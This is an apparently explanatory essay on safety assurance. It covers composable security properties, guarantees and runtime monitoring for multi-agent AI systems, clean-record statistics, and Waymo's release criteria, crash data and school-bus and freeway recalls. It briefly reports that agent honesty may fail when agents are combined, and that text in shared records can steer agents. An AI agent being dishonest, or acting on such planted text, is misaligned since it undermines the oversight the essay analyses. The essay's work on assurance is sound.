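The first system counts the secret messages it sends and receives. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly outputs whether the count was odd or even. Because it sends secret messages at random, this output gives no information about the messages it received. The second system does the same, except that it stops counting when another system signals it to.

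The two systems are now connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and the first system's "stop" goes to the second. Every message between them adds one to both counts. After three such messages, both systems output "odd". If a secret message also reaches the first system from outside, its count is four, so it outputs "even" while the second still outputs "odd". Anyone who sees both outputs then knows that a secret message came from outside, even though neither system has broken its own rule.

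This is a small leak, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. McCullough's solution was a stricter property called *restrictiveness*, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes as one that connected systems keep if each of them has it. Roughly, it requires that a secret input followed by a public one has the same visible effects as the public input alone. The second system fails this test before anyone connects it, because one more secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. But the test also rejects systems that would be secure on their own.

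Engineers can also restrict the connections. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that joined systems keep noninterference when there is no feedback between them, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. The two counting systems form a feedback loop, since each affects the other's count. Feedback was also one of Leveson's reasons for doubting that engineers can analyse a system part by part.

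### What AI agents can guarantee

A certifier can reason from safe parts to a safe whole under three conditions. The property has to still hold when the parts are joined, the interfaces have to include every way the parts can affect each other, and something has to enforce the assumptions while the system runs.

Some limits on AI agents meet all three. If payment software allows each of ten agents to pay out up to £50 a day, and they have no other way to pay, together they can't pay out more than £500 a day, whatever they tell each other. Spending limits add up in the same way as privacy losses. Nobody has shown that honesty or a tendency to refuse harmful requests survives when agents are combined, and Vaid's experiments are evidence that honesty often doesn't.

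Complete interfaces are harder to build for agents, because agents exchange ordinary language and often share files and memory. A sentence in a shared record can change what the next agent does, even if its author meant it only as information. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) review work on separating agents from users, tools, other agents and the outside world. They conclude that systems are safer when their structure enforces these boundaries than when written instructions do. But agents can't build on work that the separation hides from them.

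An agent's guarantees are also usually probabilistic. Suppose each of 20 agents breaks its contract in at most one task in 1,000, as long as the others keep theirs. The chance that any of them breaks its contract on a shared task is then at most 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent, even if their failures are related. A certifier can use that figure, but it covers only the first violation. After that, the other agents' assumptions may no longer hold, and the figure doesn't limit how many of them will also break their contracts. If each violation leads to one bad payment that costs £50, the loss could be £50 if one agent fails or £1,000 if all 20 do.

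Monitoring can limit this. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a contract while the agent works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* discusses isolating the agent, so that a guarantee applies to any agent in the same deployment, whichever model it uses. The developer then needs evidence about the access controls and outside services rather than the model's character.

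Neither approach is a general method for teams of agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no general framework for verifying a multi-agent system from its parts, and lists contracts between agents as a research goal. For now, the most dependable guarantees concern things ordinary software can block, such as payments, accounts and recipients. The hospital could let its second agent email only addresses inside the hospital. If the agents had no other way to send data out, nobody would have to predict what they might say to each other.

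## Can accident records confirm what the bundle predicted?

Few systems come with a guarantee as firm as a blocked email address, so the obvious alternative is to run the whole system and count its accidents. This doesn't require a list of hazards or a model of how the parts interact, because the count includes every accident, whatever its cause. But people have to use the system before its accidents can be counted, and if accidents are rare, counting them takes a very long time.

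### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

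p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is the shortcut behind the earlier bounds on the chatbot's and the refund agent's failures.

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe would have only a 22 per cent chance. If one person died, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

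Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli, who doubted that experiments could show software failures to be independent, made a similar argument about testing a single program. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. They also examined models that project a failure rate from how quickly testers find and fix bugs, and concluded that these would also need far too much testing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore combine tests with an argument about the design.

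### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has both a bundle of measures and a large record of outcomes. Before releasing a new version of its driving system, Waymo reviews it against twelve criteria, which its staff describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
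|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what damage would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance | How well it responds when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
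| Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law in tests and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it performs where serious injury is likely, and how fast new situations of this kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
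| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service finds new sources of harm |

Waymo's reviewers consider the results together and form a qualitative judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think a fully numerical total of the risk is unachievable at present. The company sets a target for each criterion before the review. No criterion takes priority over the others, and none is a formal condition for release, although single events have blocked releases in the past. This approach avoids the arbitrary weights of a composite score, but outsiders can't check the judgement because the paper gives neither the targets nor the results.

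Everyone involved in the decision works for Waymo. Each criterion has an owner, who reports on how the new version did. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects it. The board can also limit how many miles the new version drives, in which cities, and how quickly it spreads through the fleet. The board therefore approves the car for a particular use, which is a smaller claim than saying it is safe anywhere. A separate team at Waymo writes a safety case, with the criteria as its main branches. Favarò and colleagues add that the criteria are insufficient without the processes and resources behind them.

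### 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
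| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The first row works out to about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, allowing only for chance, but even 85 per cent would be a very large improvement.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records and official estimates of miles driven. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure in the last row to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per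 cent.

Waymo chose the comparison and did the calculation, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Outsiders still depend on Waymo to report its crashes, though NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps.

A more serious doubt is that the human average includes people who are drunk or tired, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that such differences can change the human figure dramatically. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Waymo adjusts for road type and location, which removes some of this problem. Even if a fairer benchmark cut the human figure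 to a fifth, human drivers would still have had about 12 serious crashes to Waymo's 3. The age of human-driven cars doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

Accident records are not yet enough to answer RAND's question about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, so it doesn't report deaths separately. As partial evidence, it simulated past fatal crashes from one Arizona city, replacing a human driver with its own system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Humans had caused all these crashes, so the simulation can't include new kinds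 that a computer might cause.

The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so a version used for nine weeks would cover about 18 million miles. If it had no serious crash in that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its serious-crash rate at 0.17 per million miles, only a little below the human rate of 0.21, and Waymo might already have replaced that version by then.

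### The school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, the district wrote in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

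Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 then changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do. Together, the feature and the new release meant that the software could treat a car stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and drive on. The older feature had caused no known trouble of this kind before the change, so the failure came from the interaction between the two, as it did with the pairs of agent updates that were each safe alone.

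Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also declined a request from Austin's schools to keep its cars away at pick-up and drop-off times, because it believed the new software was good enough.

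The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

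That case suggests that the update could have worked as intended and still left the cars unsafe around school buses. Waymo had corrected one kind of failure, but this was a different kind, involving a person whom tests of the driving software alone would leave out. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had been adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The query does not establish that the recall was inadequate, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

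These failures barely affect the crash record. Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 stopped school buses a year, wrongly passes 1 in 100 of them, and hits a child in 1 in 1,000 of those passes (all three figures are invented). It would wrongly pass 200 buses a year and hit a child about once in five years. If an update made the fleet ten times worse at this, it would hit two children a year. Adding two serious crashes to Waymo's three would still leave the total more than 90 per cent below the figure for human drivers.

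The lack of collisions also doesn't show that passing a bus is nearly harmless. Even if none of the 29 violations in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the rule of three.

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether its cars are worse around school buses than human drivers are. That would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, which isn't public, and a comparable figure for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. The criterion on rules of the road should have covered this behaviour. Without seeing the targets, outsiders can't tell whether the August release missed a target, met a target that was too lenient, or met a good target in tests that didn't include the right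 kind of bus stop.

### Koopman's case against net risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued that a good overall death count is not enough. In a 2024 paper, he and the law professor William Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They think the public would reject such cars, and would be right to ask for more than fewer deaths overall.

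Koopman and Widen accept that driverless cars must cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they do not consider this sufficient. They also want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, follow industry safety standards, and meet the standard of care that the law expects of a human driver. Under that standard of care, a car that runs stop signs is driving negligently even if its overall safety record is excellent.

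A good total can also hide where the improvement came from. In another of their examples, a new car has 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average car, but only because it has automatic emergency braking. The same car would be even safer with a person driving instead of its computer, but the total doesn't show this.

Those who put total harm first reply that delay has victims too. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the early release prevented more harm. Waymo's own figures make the point more strongly. Over 100 million miles, its cars have about 20 fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If people would otherwise have made the same journeys in ordinary cars, stopping the service for that distance would cost about 20 serious crashes, in order to prevent violations that had not, as far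 as anyone has reported, injured a child. (NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in California in January 2026.)

This is a strong argument against shutting Waymo down, but Austin's schools only wanted the cars off the road at certain hours. If those hours accounted for a tenth of the miles, Waymo would still have avoided about 18 of the 20 crashes with the pause in place. And Koopman and Widen's objection is strongest where a company could fix a repeated failure at reasonable cost.

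Even someone who cares only about total harm has reason to watch each function separately. Every car in the fleet has the same computer driver, so a bad update can make thousands of cars worse within days, which has no equivalent among human drivers. An average over several years would barely move until people had been hurt, whereas the school-bus violations appeared within weeks.

The remaining disagreement is about fairness, and more data won't resolve it. Somebody has to decide whether one group may face a higher risk so that everyone else faces a lower one. Waymo's record shows no higher risk for pedestrians in general, who had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, but children at bus stops are far too small a group to noticeably affect that figure. The public may also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which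 people would tolerate driverless cars four or five times as safe, but would broadly accept only those a hundred times as safe. Waymo is about 19 times as safe by its count of serious crashes.

### What the record confirms

If Waymo's bundle amounted to a prediction that its cars would injure fewer people in five metropolitan areas than human drivers do, the prediction was right. This is evidence that a bundle can predict outcomes, at least when the system does one job in a limited setting and its developer keeps monitoring it.

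The evidence is weaker outside that setting. Waymo leaves freeways out of its crash comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. In July 2026 it recalled its cars because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one reason was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, an error much like the one with the school buses. Yet between 1 October and 9 November the cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned them from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. At the end of the month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for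 the closed lanes and once because they didn't reliably stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. It stopped using freeways to remedy the first problem but had no remedy yet for the second.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. But the same review process had presumably approved the versions that drove into those lanes, so success on city streets was not good evidence about freeways.

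Accident records also cannot show which of the twelve criteria mattered. Waymo puts only approved versions into service, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. Its record may be due more to the sensors, the remote assistants or the limits on mileage than to the review. The criteria also overlap with the record that is supposed to confirm them, because the predicted collision rate is based partly on collisions from earlier versions.

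Researchers would need the scores and crash rates of many versions, preferably from several companies, to tell which criteria are useful. Serious crashes are too rare for comparing versions, but a version that drove 18 million miles at Waymo's average rate would have about 12 crashes with some injury. With enough versions, researchers could check whether those with better scores had fewer such crashes. Waymo already publishes its crash data, but it would also have to publish the scores and which version each car was running.

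### Why frontier AI has no such record

Developers of the most advanced AI models can't yet do what Waymo did, even though they have far more users. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure to road accidents, at least after adjusting for the type of street, but the number of conversations is a much worse measure of exposure to harm from AI. A million conversations about recipes provide almost no evidence about what a model would do for someone planning a cyberattack. Developers would have to count the opportunities for harm separately, which is difficult because the people who create them usually try to hide what they are doing.

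Crashes are also easier to notice than harm from AI models. Sensors on Waymo's cars record every collision, and the law requires the company to report them. AI developers rarely learn what a user did after a conversation.

Human benchmarks are also rare. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a national count of how often human engineers delete a production database by mistake, or how often human experts unwittingly help a terrorist. For some uses, no person has ever done the same job. No human adviser, for example, answers millions of people a day, as a single model may.

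The worst harms raise a further problem, because a developer can't let a model contribute to a few catastrophes in order to estimate their rate. Waymo, by contrast, could learn from the first few school buses its cars passed and then change the software. A clean record alone would have to last about 3,000 years to show that a catastrophe happens less than once in 1,000 years.

Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a year without accidents across a million copies is much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent years would be. Running more copies therefore doesn't shorten the wait for a useful accident record the way running more cars does. A new attack or a more capable model can also make the old record a poor guide.

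Predicting the worst harms from milder ones is also less promising for chatbots than for cars. Car crashes of different severity have much in common, so a system that avoids most injuries will probably avoid many deaths, though Koopman and Widen question how accurate such forecasts will be. A chatbot's everyday mistakes may be unrelated to the way it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Predictions about narrower AI products are much easier to check against records. The online shop can see every payment its refund agent makes in its bank statements, compare the agent's errors with those its staff used to make, and afford a few wrong refunds while it learns.
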